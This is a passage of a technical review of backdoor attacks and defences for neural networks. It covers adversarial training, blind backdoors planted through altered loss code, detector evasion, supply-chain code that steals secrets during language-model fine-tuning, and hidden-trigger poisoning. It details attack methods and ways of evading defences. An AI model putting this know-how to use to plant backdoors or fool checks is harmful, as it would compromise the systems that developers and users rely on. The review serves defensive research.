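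A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined pixel perturbations, with a budget of 2/255, and spatial distortions in a method they call composite adversarial training. Against seven attacks using dirty-label patches on 1% of the images, it cut average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97.24% to 2.44%, and no attack succeeded more than 5.48% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average success was 5.46%, though one blended pattern still worked 22.88% of the time, and accuracy fell from 75.89% to 56.18%.

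That is a large loss of accuracy. Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a model after training, kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88.20% with an average attack success of 7.77%, but unlike composite training, it needs clean data. Gao and colleagues didn't report how well their models resisted adversarial examples, and a budget of 2/255 is only a quarter of the usual one, so it is unclear whether these models are robust in the normal sense.

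They also designed an attack for a victim known to use adversarial training. The attacker makes small changes $\delta_i$ to correctly labelled training images and keeps the trigger $t$ for test time:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i \ell\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x_i+t),\,y_t\big),\qquad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_i\max_{z_i\in\mathcal{B}(x_i+\delta_i)}\ell\big(f_\tau(z_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The right-hand expression is the victim's adversarial training on the altered images, with perturbation set $\mathcal{B}$. In the left-hand expression, the attacker chooses the alterations so that the resulting model assigns triggered images to the target class $y_t$. Solving this exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate alteration. Gao and colleagues instead chose alterations that push a substitute model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants, and retrained the substitute from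 time to time.

The attack changed 1% of the images by up to 16/255. It succeeded 48.68% of the time against ordinary training and 2.49% of the time against adversarial training at 8/255. The researchers didn't test it against composite training. They suspect it failed against adversarial training because the optimisation problem is so hard. Its modest success against ordinary training supports that explanation, so a better optimiser might make the attack more effective.

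### Why the results differ

Adversarial training can raise a backdoor's success rate only if the attack sometimes fails on a normally trained model. The patches in Weng and colleagues' main experiment succeeded between 3.9% and 64.1% of the time under ordinary training, so they had room to improve. Dirty-label patches usually start near 100%, so adversarial training can do little except leave them there or weaken them. The AEGIS study used dirty labels throughout, and the trigger that gained most from adversarial training was the faint adversarial pattern on MNIST, which the normally trained model had learned badly. It worked more than twice as often on the robust model.

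Whether a strong attack stays strong depends mainly on whether the perturbation set can imitate or cancel the trigger. A simple case shows why. Suppose that the network detects the trigger with a weighted sum of pixel values, $w\cdot x$, and that adding the trigger changes the image by $\Delta$. Under a pixel budget $\epsilon$, an adversary can raise or lower the sum by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the total size of the weights. To be robust, the detector must respond to the triggered image even after the adversary has lowered the sum, and ignore the clean image even after the adversary has raised it. That requires

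$$w\cdot\Delta \;>\; 2\epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

But $w\cdot\Delta$ can't exceed $\|w\|_1\max_i|\Delta_i|$, so the condition can hold only if the trigger changes at least one pixel value by more than $2\epsilon$.

With a budget of 8/255, the threshold is 16 levels. A white square on a dark background far exceeds it, and the network can put all its weight on those few pixels. A cartoon blended in at 10% opacity changes a value by at most 25.5 levels, and by more than 16 only where the cartoon and the photograph differ by over 160. Those places vary between photographs, so a robust detector has no fixed set of pixels to use. This reasoning assumes a linear network, but the prediction holds up well for real ones. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested both triggers on CIFAR-10 with this budget and 10% of the images poisoned. After adversarial training,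 the white square still succeeded 100% of the time and the blended cartoon 3.37% of the time.

The 2025 thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* reverses Weng and colleagues' result even more clearly. Its backdoor worked every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training, whatever share of the data was poisoned. With 5% poisoned, the adversarially trained model got 7% of its training examples wrong, compared with 1% for the ordinary model. The adversarially trained model got only 2% wrong without poison, so the extra errors are about as numerous as the poisoned examples, which it had failed to learn. Manoj and Blum's theorem describes this conflict.

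The size of the perturbation set doesn't fully explain these results. Gao and colleagues' checkerboard stopped working at 16/255, even though a checkerboard easily exceeds the 32-level threshold for the linear case at that budget. Their low poisoning rate of 0.5% may be part of the reason, since Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training suppresses even patches when only a small share of the data is poisoned. But a low rate alone is evidently not enough to suppress a backdoor, because Weng and colleagues' patch still succeeded 88.9% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and a budget of 8/255.

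### Filtering out what adversarial training can't remove

Zhao and Wressnegger divide backdoors into those that survive adversarial training, which they call Category A, and those that don't, Category B. They then deal with the survivors separately. Their method, A-ABL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Attack every training image with a small budget of 2/255 and discard the images whose predicted class is hard to change. An ordinary model's answer on a clean image usually changes easily, but a bold patch holds the prediction in place.
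3. Train a new model adversarially on the remaining images, with a budget of 8/255.

The filter doesn't have to find all the poison, because adversarial training takes care of the triggers it misses. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of poisoned images from 10% to 0.13% for the basic patch, but left the share for the blended trigger unchanged at about 10%. The final success rates, in per cent, show how the two steps complement each other:

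| Attack | Trigger | Adversarial training alone | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 100.00 | 1.26 |
| Trojan | Patch | 100.00 | 1.44 |
| CLB | Patch, correct labels | 99.97 | 0.59 |
| IAB | Stripes adapted to each image | 99.83 | 6.88 |
| Blend | Faint picture over the whole image | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| SSBA | Faint pattern adapted to each image | 7.57 | 4.94 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 3.61 | 3.31 |

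Average backdoor success fell from 59.19% to 3.00%. Clean accuracy was about the same (82.90% against 83.42%), as was accuracy under adversarial attack (47.15% against 46.65%). A defender already planning to use adversarial training therefore loses almost no accuracy.

The stripes in the IAB row also give the clearest evidence that the amount of poison matters. After filtering, only 0.32% of the images carried them. Ordinary training on these images still produced a backdoor that worked 99.93% of the time, while adversarial training limited its success rate to 6.88%. The method worked less well when the researchers raised the poisoning rate for WaNet to 20%, with the attack's success rate rising to 14.28% and clean accuracy falling to 72.17%. They tested only existing attacks, so it is not known whether an attacker could design a trigger fragile enough to pass the filter and robust enough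 to survive the final training.

The filter also rests on a disputed observation. Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, counted how many steps of projected gradient descent it took to change a backdoored model's answer. Poisoned images took more steps than clean ones for all six attacks they tried, including Blend and WaNet. Zhao and Wressnegger had found poisoned images from those two attacks about as fragile as clean ones. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the answer can take more steps than usual to change and still change within a budget of 2/255. But Yin and colleagues also found the model's answer harder to change on WaNet images than on ordinary patched ones, the reverse of what Zhao and Wressnegger saw. This dispute is about ordinary models and doesn't affect the results for adversarially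 trained ones, where Zhao and Wressnegger agree with Gao and colleagues that WaNet and the blended trigger mostly fail.

An attacker who controls training might be able to blur the line between the two categories. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, Grond, whose trigger is a faint adversarial perturbation that works on any image, the kind of change a pixel budget should cover. As the model learns the backdoor, the attacker repeatedly prunes the neurons most closely tied to it, which spreads the backdoor through the network. Grond withstood nine pruning and fine-tuning defences better than twelve earlier attacks did. One of those defences, I-BAU, resembles adversarial training in that it fine-tunes the finished model on perturbations chosen to mislead it. But Grond's resistance to I-BAU doesn't establish that a faint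 trigger can survive adversarial training from scratch.

### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

A defender who receives a finished model can't filter its training data. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to remove the backdoor and add robustness at the same time. They start from the finding that when they changed clean images just enough to produce any wrong answer, a backdoored model assigned more than 40% of them to the target class, whereas a clean model spread its errors about evenly over the classes. In the backdoored model, the feature representations of these adversarial examples also resembled those of triggered images.

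For a linear classifier, they prove that part of the adversarial perturbation $r$ must point in the direction of the trigger $P$. If $r_P$ is that part, $\ell$ the number of poisoned examples, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the model separates clean images, then under certain conditions

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\ell^2|P|^4+\big(\ell|P|^2+\sqrt2K/(e^{\tau}+K)\big)^2}}.$$

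As the amount of poison grows, the right side approaches about 0.38. That is a substantial overlap for two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is too small to support Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger.

Their method, PUD, fine-tunes the model on adversarial examples made from a small set of images, some of which may be poisoned. Adversarial training on the original data can strengthen a backdoor because every dirty-label image with the trigger has the attacker's label. PUD's fine-tuning weakens it because most images in the small set are clean, so examples whose features inside the network resemble those of triggered images mostly have their true labels. Training on them breaks the link between these features and the target class. PUD then repeats the process, averages successive versions of the model, removes images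 on which the original and repaired models disagree, and trains the model to unlearn them.

On CIFAR-10, PUD cut the success of the basic patch from 100% to 1.44% and that of WaNet from 99.50% to 0.76%. For the blended trigger, Niu and colleagues report that backdoor success fell from 100% to 0.55%, while the same model's accuracy under adversarial attack rose from 0.24% to 59.35%. In a separate comparison, accuracy under adversarial attack was 76.13% with PUD and 77.49% with standard adversarial training. These figures are far above the 45% to 47% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured for adversarial training on the same dataset, so the attack used in that comparison was probably weaker than theirs.

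Newer results on ImageNet raise doubts about whether such repairs work in general. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tests SAU, another defence that fine-tunes a finished model on adversarial examples. The warping trigger's success fell to 0.2%, but the basic patch still worked 99.5% of the time and the blended trigger 65.2%. This looks like Zhao and Wressnegger's division again, with the patch surviving and the warping disappearing. But which triggers survive can depend on the kind of repair. In the same test, plain fine-tuning without adversarial examples reduced the patch's success to 0.7% and left the blended trigger's at 99.9%.

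### Triggers that switch robustness off

In all these experiments, the trigger alone is supposed to produce the wrong answer. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, by Liu, Khalil and colleagues, describes AdvTrojan, an attack in which the trigger only makes the model vulnerable. The model answers correctly when an input has either the trigger or a small adversarial perturbation, but fails when it has both.

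The attacker starts with an ordinary model $C_0$, which adversarial examples fool easily. He then trains the victim model $C$ to minimise four losses:

$$\begin{aligned}&L\big(C(x),y\big)+L\big(C(A(x)),y\big)\\&+L\big(C(x+t),C_0(x+t)\big)+L\big(C(A_0(x+t)),C_0(A_0(x+t))\big).\end{aligned}$$

$A$ makes an adversarial example against $C$, and $A_0$ makes one against $C_0$. The two losses on the first line train $C$ on clean and adversarial examples with correct labels. The losses on the second line train $C$ to copy $C_0$ when the trigger $t$ is present, including its mistakes on adversarial examples. The attacker can later prepare perturbations on $C_0$, without access to the deployed model.

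Liu and colleagues call the outcome fake robustness and report success rates close to 100% in most of their experiments. A customer who tests the model with standard adversarial attacks will find it robust, because the tests don't include the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that changes the model's answer by itself, and this backdoor doesn't have one. The attacker's adversarial training therefore helps hide the backdoor. The results don't show how such a trigger would fare if an honest developer trained the final model on poisoned data.

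*Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses no trigger. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages their updates. A malicious participant can multiply their update so that it outweighs the rest and replaces the shared model with one that isn't robust. In a test on CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy under adversarial attack from 42.7% to 0.4%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. The researchers call this a backdoor, but it is better described as sabotage of the adversarial training, because the damage affects every input.

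Adversarial training can produce something like a trigger without an attacker. To save time, developers sometimes replace the multi-step search for an adversarial perturbation with a single step. Models trained this way may suddenly lose their robustness to every attack except the one used in training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It classified 76.62% of images correctly under the single-step attack and none under a ten-step attack.

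They argue that the single-step perturbations come to contain a pattern characteristic of each class, which the model learns as a shortcut, much as it would learn a trigger. When they added a penalty that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class, the collapse didn't occur, and the final model classified 33.99% of images correctly under the ten-step attack. Unlike a planted trigger, the pattern wasn't chosen by anyone, and it indicates the correct class. But a collapsed model has very little robustness, so researchers who used single-step training without checking for the collapse could attribute a backdoor's survival to adversarial training when the training had failed.

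## Blind backdoors planted through the training code

Most of the attacks described so far leave poisoned examples in the training data, where a defender can look for them. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack through the training code instead. The attacker alters the part of a training program that computes the loss, and a victim later runs the program on clean data. The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the types of network the victim might use, but never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, which is why the researchers call the attack blind.

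### Poison that exists only during training

A training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The attacker's altered loss code also copies the batch, adds the trigger to some or all of the copies and gives them the attacker's labels. It computes a second loss on these copies and combines it with the first. The victim's unmodified optimiser then trains the model on both the original task and the backdoor, without the triggered copies ever entering the dataset.

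In the paper's notation, a function $\mu$ turns an input $x$ into a triggered input $x^*=\mu(x)$, and a function $\nu$ assigns its label, $y^*=\nu(x,y)$. For a simple patch attack, $\mu$ pastes the patch and $\nu$ always returns the target class. But $\nu$ can also depend on the input and its true label, so the backdoor can make the model perform a second task instead of always predicting the target class.

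A data poisoner has to get examples into the dataset, which is hard if the victim takes all the pictures with secure cameras. Poisoners also usually control only a small share of the data, whereas malicious loss code can add the backdoor loss to every batch. Defences that search the training set, such as spectral signatures, activation clustering and the filter in A-ABL, don't help against malicious loss code because the training set is clean. Some detectors compare a suspect model with models trained on clean data, but if the same code trains those models, they will have the backdoor too.

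However, a reviewer can read the file that contains the malicious lines. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular open-source libraries, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, and found that their tests for the loss checked only its shape, not its value. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes code poisoning as the backdoor attack with the widest range of victims, because many projects share the same low-level code.

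### Balancing the losses

The altered code has to combine its losses into one number:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}}=\alpha_0\,\ell_m+\alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}\;\big[+\,\alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}\big].$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the victim's main task and $\ell_{m^*}$ the loss on the backdoor task. The optional evasion loss, $\ell_{ev}$, trains the model to look normal to a detector. The weights $\alpha$ can't be negative and must add up to 1.

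The model won't learn the backdoor if the backdoor's weight is too small, but if the weight is too large, the model does badly at its main task and the victim won't deploy it. An attacker who runs the training can try several weights and keep the best. A blind attacker has to choose the weight before knowing the data or the network, and can't change it after releasing the code. The best weight may also change during training, since the backdoor is usually much easier to learn than the main task.

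The code therefore recalculates the weights as training proceeds, using the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It computes the gradient of each loss, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla\ell_i\Big\|_2^2\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i\alpha_i=1,\quad\alpha_i\ge 0.$$

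Suppose a model has only two parameters, the main loss has gradient $(2,0)$ and the backdoor loss has gradient $(0,1)$. If the main loss gets weight $\alpha$ and the backdoor loss gets $1-\alpha$, the combined gradient is $(2\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$ and its squared length is $4\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$. This is smallest when $8\alpha=2(1-\alpha)$, so the main loss gets weight 1/5, the backdoor loss gets 4/5, and the combined gradient is $(0.4,\,0.8)$.

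MGDA keeps the loss with the larger gradient from dominating. A small step of size $\eta$ against the combined gradient lowers the main loss by about $(2\times0.4)\,\eta$ and the backdoor loss by about $(1\times0.8)\,\eta$, so both fall by about $0.8\eta$. With equal weights, the combined gradient would be $(1,\,0.5)$, and the main loss would fall four times as fast as the backdoor loss.

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) gives an explicit formula for the weights that make the combined gradient of two losses as short as possible. For more than two losses, it uses this formula inside the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an iterative method. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the same solver. A small enough step against the shortest combination lowers every loss, unless the combination is zero. For example, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ cancel. *Conflict-Averse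 Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) explains that the gradients must cancel in this way at any point where no loss can improve without making another worse.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared MGDA with fixed, equal weights on a model with two backdoors. MGDA gave 96.04% accuracy on the main task and 95.47% and 95.17% on the backdoor tasks, while equal weights gave 94.48%, 94.03% and 93.13%. They put MGDA's advantage on the main task at 3% or more, but the difference here is only 1.56 percentage points. Equal weights did reasonably well in this test, so the better argument for MGDA is that a blind attacker cannot find out in advance whether fixed weights will work.

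### What the backdoors did

All the victims in the experiments used ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Main task | Trigger | Backdoor task | Main accuracy, without / with backdoor | Backdoor accuracy, without / with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3 / 65.3 | 0 / 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1 / 69.1 | 0 / 99 |
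| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1 / 68.9 | 0 / 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Toy figure | Answer "hen" | 69.1 / 68.7 | 0 / 99 |
| Read two-digit numbers | Two pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8 / 96.0 | 1 to 10 / 95 |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3 / 86.9 | 4 / 62 |
| Rate film reviews | A name | Answer "positive" | 91.4 / 91.3 | 53 / 98 |

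On ImageNet, the backdoors worked 99% of the time, and accuracy on the main task changed by no more than half a percentage point. For the physical trigger, a toy Android figure, the code drew green and yellow rectangles on the training images. The researchers then tested the backdoor with a real toy in photographs they took at a zoo.

The second model, the "calculator", recognizes two-digit numbers made of MNIST digits. Given an image of 73 without a trigger, it outputs 73. One pattern in the corner makes it output the sum of the digits, 10, and another makes it output their product, 21. The attacker doesn't need to know which numbers the victim's images contain, because the code can calculate each false label from the true one.

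The third model counts the faces in a photograph, as a shop might do to measure how busy it is. When one pixel is turned off, the model uses the same five outputs to indicate which of four chosen people is present, or that none of them is. It was right 62% of the time on this identification task. This backdoor requires more from the attacker than the others, since the code has to find out who is in each training picture, which it can do by reading the picture's metadata or running a face classifier. The attacker must also know in advance whom to recognise.

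The film-review backdoor needs no change to the input at test time. The researchers altered a language model's training code to replace part of some reviews with the name of Ed Wood, a director known as the worst of all time, and label those reviews positive. The finished model then rated scathing reviews as positive if they mentioned him, even when the writers had no part in the attack. Few reviews in the test set mentioned Wood, so the 98% probably comes mostly from reviews into which the researchers had inserted his name. The clean model's score of 53% supports this, because adding a name to a balanced set of good and bad reviews should produce about that score.

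### Hiding from detectors

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the nine-pixel ImageNet backdoor against three defences. Neural Cleanse easily found the backdoor in a model trained without the evasion loss. With the evasion loss, the altered code ran a similar search for small patches during training and taught the model to classify images correctly despite the patches it found. Neural Cleanse then found only a patch larger than the one it found for a model with no backdoor. The real trigger still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on the main task fell by 0.9 percentage points.

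The second defence, SentiNet, checks which part of an image most influences the model's answer. A different evasion loss made the influential regions similar with and without the trigger. This hid the backdoor from SentiNet and lowered main accuracy by 0.3 points. The backdoor's success rate was 99.97%.

The third defence, gradient shaping, limits the size of each gradient and adds noise, so a few unusual examples can't influence the model much. It suppressed an ordinary attack that poisoned 1% of the data. Without an evasion loss, the blind attack still succeeded 99.15% of the time, because the altered code added the backdoor loss to every batch and triggered inputs weren't unusual.

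The researchers conclude that a blind attack can evade any known defence. Three tests of one backdoor are limited evidence for that claim, although the researchers chose the defences to represent broader families. A more practical problem is that someone who trains a model on trusted data has little reason to run a backdoor detector.

### If the victim trains adversarially

No published experiment appears to test the blind attack on an adversarially trained model. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of 20 attacks and 32 defences, includes the blind attack but not standard adversarial training. The following discussion is therefore analysis, not an experimental finding.

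The altered code could add the trigger after the worst-case search for a perturbation $\delta$ or before it:

$$\text{after: } L\big(\theta,\,\mu(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)\qquad\qquad\text{before: } \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L\big(\theta,\,\mu(x)+\delta,\,y^*\big).$$

If the trigger is added after the search, the model learns it on perturbed images, but those perturbations target the main task, not the trigger. The trigger doesn't have to survive a worst-case attack during training, and it may not need to at test time, because nobody is likely to perturb triggered images then. If the trigger is added before the search, the loss is the same as for a dirty-label patch, and training should make a bold trigger robust. That requires a second search for each batch, which could nearly double the training time. Adding the trigger after the search would be harder to notice, because a seven-step search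 already needs about eight passes through the network in each direction, so a few more make less difference than they would in ordinary training.

The search may also call the altered loss function. It would then look for perturbations that raise a mixture of the main and backdoor losses, which could leave the model less robust than the victim intended. A standard robustness test might reveal this.

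If the victim trains on both clean and perturbed images, the backdoor adds a third loss for MGDA to balance. If the gradients are $(2,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the weights are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and a small step lowers each loss by only $0.44\eta$, compared with $0.8\eta$ in the example with two gradients. Adding a loss can never make the shortest combination of gradients longer, because giving the new loss a weight of zero recovers the old combination. Training may therefore be slower, or the model may end up worse at one of its tasks. Nobody knows how large this effect would be in a network with millions of parameters.

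Whether a one-pixel trigger conflicts with the robust loss depends on how the perturbation set measures a change. Turning a black pixel white changes its values by 255 levels, far more than a pixel budget of 8/255 allows. The L2 length of this change is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, which also exceeds the budget of 0.5 in the AEGIS study. Under an L2 budget of 2, or a rule that allows arbitrary changes to a few pixels, the triggered image would lie in the clean image's neighbourhood. The robust and backdoor losses would then conflict, as they do for a faint dirty-label trigger, and their gradients would largely cancel. Even then, the search would have to find the right pixel among some 50,000 in an ImageNet picture.

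In Manoj and Blum's theorem, a conflict of this kind produces a high training loss. But the victim of a blind attack gets the loss from the attacker's code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious code that reports the honest main-task loss while adding the attacker's gradients to the update. The victim would therefore have to measure the worst-case loss again with independent code. Manoj and Blum note that certifying a model's robustness requires clean validation data, which the victim of a blind attack has. But this check could only catch triggers inside the perturbation set.

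Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov come closest to testing a robust model in their Neural Cleanse experiment. Their evasion loss is a kind of adversarial training, because the attack code searches for patches that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them. The backdoor survived, but the attacker had designed the search. A victim would choose the perturbation set independently, and it might include the trigger.

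Attackers who control the whole training run have planted backdoors in robust models. In AdvTrojan, Liu and colleagues trained a model for adversarial robustness and a backdoor at the same time, so the two aims can coexist in one network. Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training against Grond, their attack with a faint adversarial trigger, on three types of network for CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate fell from 98.04% to 89.69% on the first, from 90.10% to 85.78% on the second and from 81.07% to 64.30% on the third. The backdoor clearly survived, but these drops contradict their statement that adversarial training doesn't reduce the attack's success.

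That is surprising for a trigger so faint, since adversarial training suppressed the faint triggers that Zhao and Wressnegger tested. One possible reason is that the training used a smaller perturbation budget. The first network classified 88.56% of clean images correctly and 62.24% under adversarial attack, compared with the roughly 83% and 47% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured with a budget of 8/255. A weaker test attack could explain the higher accuracy under attack, but not the higher accuracy on clean images. Grond's attacker also has the training data and edits the network's neurons as it learns, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker with neither kind of access.

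### Certificates and signed computations

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss certified robustness as a possible defence. A certificate for a given perturbation budget rules out any backdoor whose trigger fits that budget, but it doesn't help against triggers outside that budget, such as a toy in a photograph or a name in a review. They add that a model certified for one measure of change may be vulnerable under another, and that some small changes *should* alter the model's answer, such as a short line at the top of a handwritten 1 that can turn it into a 7.

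Weng and colleagues found that certified training made their patches more effective, which illustrates the first limit. Certificates still have an advantage over adversarial training here, because the victim can compute them after training with software from another source, whereas adversarial training depends on the loss code that the attacker may have altered.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose their own defence, a trusted computational graph, which records every operation that leads from the model's input to the loss. A backdoor loss needs at least one extra pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would build and check the correct graph once, sign it and publish it with the model's code. The training program would then compare its graph with the signed one at every step, because an attack can succeed even if it alters only some of the batches.

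The researchers built a prototype that displays and compares graphs. They assume the attacker can change only the loss code and can't tamper with the signed graph. They know of no efficient way to evade the check while preserving the model's accuracy on its main task, but they don't prove that none exists. With adversarial training, the signed graph would also have to cover the search for worst-case inputs, or the attacker could hide extra operations there.

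### Later attacks on the software around a model

Newer attacks target code outside the loss computation. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious add-on for the software that executes a model's computations. The add-on looks like an ordinary tool for speeding up training, but it can read gradients and change them before the optimiser uses them. The attacker puts a hidden signal into a poisoned image, and the add-on strengthens the image's effect on training whenever it detects the signal. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

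The blind attack recalculates its weights from the current gradients, so Rahaman and colleagues understate what it can do when they say that, unlike their add-on, it can't react to the live state of training. The more important difference is where the code runs. An add-on that changes gradients after the loss computation could leave the loss's computational graph intact, so a comparison with the signed graph wouldn't necessarily reveal it. Package signing doesn't solve the problem either, because it confirms which package the victim installed but doesn't check what the package does during training.

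In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), the backdoor is in the random-number generator that an image-generating model uses. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so inspecting them doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Many people also run code that comes with a model they download. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require such code. They wrote a malicious version that made a language model memorise passwords and similar secrets while the victim fine-tuned it on private data. The attacker could then recover over 98% of the secrets exactly by querying the finished model, and code audits failed to stop the attack. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five sharing platforms, so the opportunity for such attacks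 is large.

Manual review may catch little malicious code. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition task with code that secretly stored training images in the model's weights. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part with help from an AI review tool. The students had little experience with deep learning, so specialists might do better. This research rarely considers robust models, and the study's threat model assumes that the victim doesn't use adversarial training.

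### Checking a training run

A reviewer can check ordinary software by recompiling the approved source code and comparing the result with the released program bit by bit. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that this can't work for a trained model, because small differences in the order of calculations add up and two untampered runs produce different weights. It recommends exact comparison for predictable steps, such as preparing the data, and certifying the process for training itself.

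Training can be repeated exactly at a modest scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier and a small language model on three types of graphics processor. They trained at higher precision, rounded the intermediate results and shared some rounding decisions with the auditor. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients and tolerates small numerical differences. It says that cryptographic proofs of training still require too much computation for routine use on large models, and that secure hardware is an incomplete safeguard.

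These methods are mainly meant to catch a contractor who departs from the agreed procedure. In a blind attack, the trainer is honest and the agreed procedure contains the backdoor, so an auditor who repeats the run with the same code will get the same backdoored model and approve it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead assumes that the training program may be malicious and may control the script, data pipeline, memory and storage. A trusted verifier who knows the model's initial state checks the run using cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of data that are quick to compute. But to recognise a malicious loss function, the verifier also needs an independent specification of the correct one.

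## Hidden triggers that never appear in the training data

Unlike a blind attacker, a hidden-trigger attacker puts altered images in the dataset. These images have correct labels and don't contain the trigger, so someone who inspects the data finds neither of the usual signs of poisoning.

### Matching the representation of a triggered image

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake lighters for bees whenever a certain coloured square is in the picture. Saha and colleagues paste the square onto a picture of a lighter to get a triggered image $\tilde{s}$, take an ordinary picture $t$ of a bee, and look for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

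$$\min_z\;\|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|z-t\|_\infty<\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ computes the feature representation in a pretrained network. The constraint keeps every pixel value of $z$ within $\epsilon$ of the bee picture's, and the researchers mostly set $\epsilon$ to 16 levels out of 255. The objective makes the representation of $z$ similar to that of the picture of the lighter with the square. The researchers solve this with projected gradient descent, which is also used to make adversarial examples. The resulting picture still looks like a bee and is labelled "bee".

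The victim downloads the same pretrained network, freezes everything except the last layer and trains that layer on data that include $z$. The last layer scores a class with a weighted sum of the representation, $w\cdot f(x)$, and

$$|w\cdot f(z)-w\cdot f(\tilde{s})|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2 .$$

If the two representations nearly coincide, the layer gives both images nearly the same score unless its weights are very large. Training it to classify $z$ as a bee therefore also trains it to classify the lighter with the square as a bee, even though the square never appears in the training data.

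A single poisoned image would work for only one lighter and one position of the square. Saha and colleagues therefore make many poisoned images together. At each step, they sample new lighter images, paste the square at random positions and pair each triggered lighter with a poisoned image nearby in feature space. They then adjust each poisoned image to bring its features closer to those of its paired lighter. As a result, the poisoned images spread over the whole region of feature space where triggered lighters lie.

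Their main experiment used AlexNet, an early image network, and ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they trained the last layer to tell the two classes apart on 800 clean images per class and 100 poisoned ones. Poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.3% to 98.2%, and on new source-class images with the trigger from 98.7% to 43.7%. With only two classes, every error on the triggered images is the attacker's target class, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes it succeeded about 82% of the time, with a larger patch relative to the image and many more poisoned images.

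Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. When Saha and colleagues instead used BadNets poison, with a visible square and false labels, accuracy on triggered images fell to 42.4%, almost the same as with hidden triggers. The amount of poison and the size of the patch mattered more. Accuracy fell to 21.4% with 400 poisoned images and to 11.8% with a square twice as wide. The attack was harder with more classes. Against a thousand-class ImageNet classifier, it succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisoned images and 63.4% of the time with 1,000.

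The researchers also tested spectral signatures, the filter that removes images far from the class average, and specified which class contained the poison. The filter removed 135 images per pair, but in eight of the ten pairs it removed none of the 100 poisoned images.

### Why the attack needs a frozen network

The attack relies on the attacker and the victim using the same $f$. Saha and colleagues loosened this condition by matching representations in an earlier layer and then retraining all three of AlexNet's final layers from scratch. The success rate was about 35%, compared with 50% when they retrained only the last layer.

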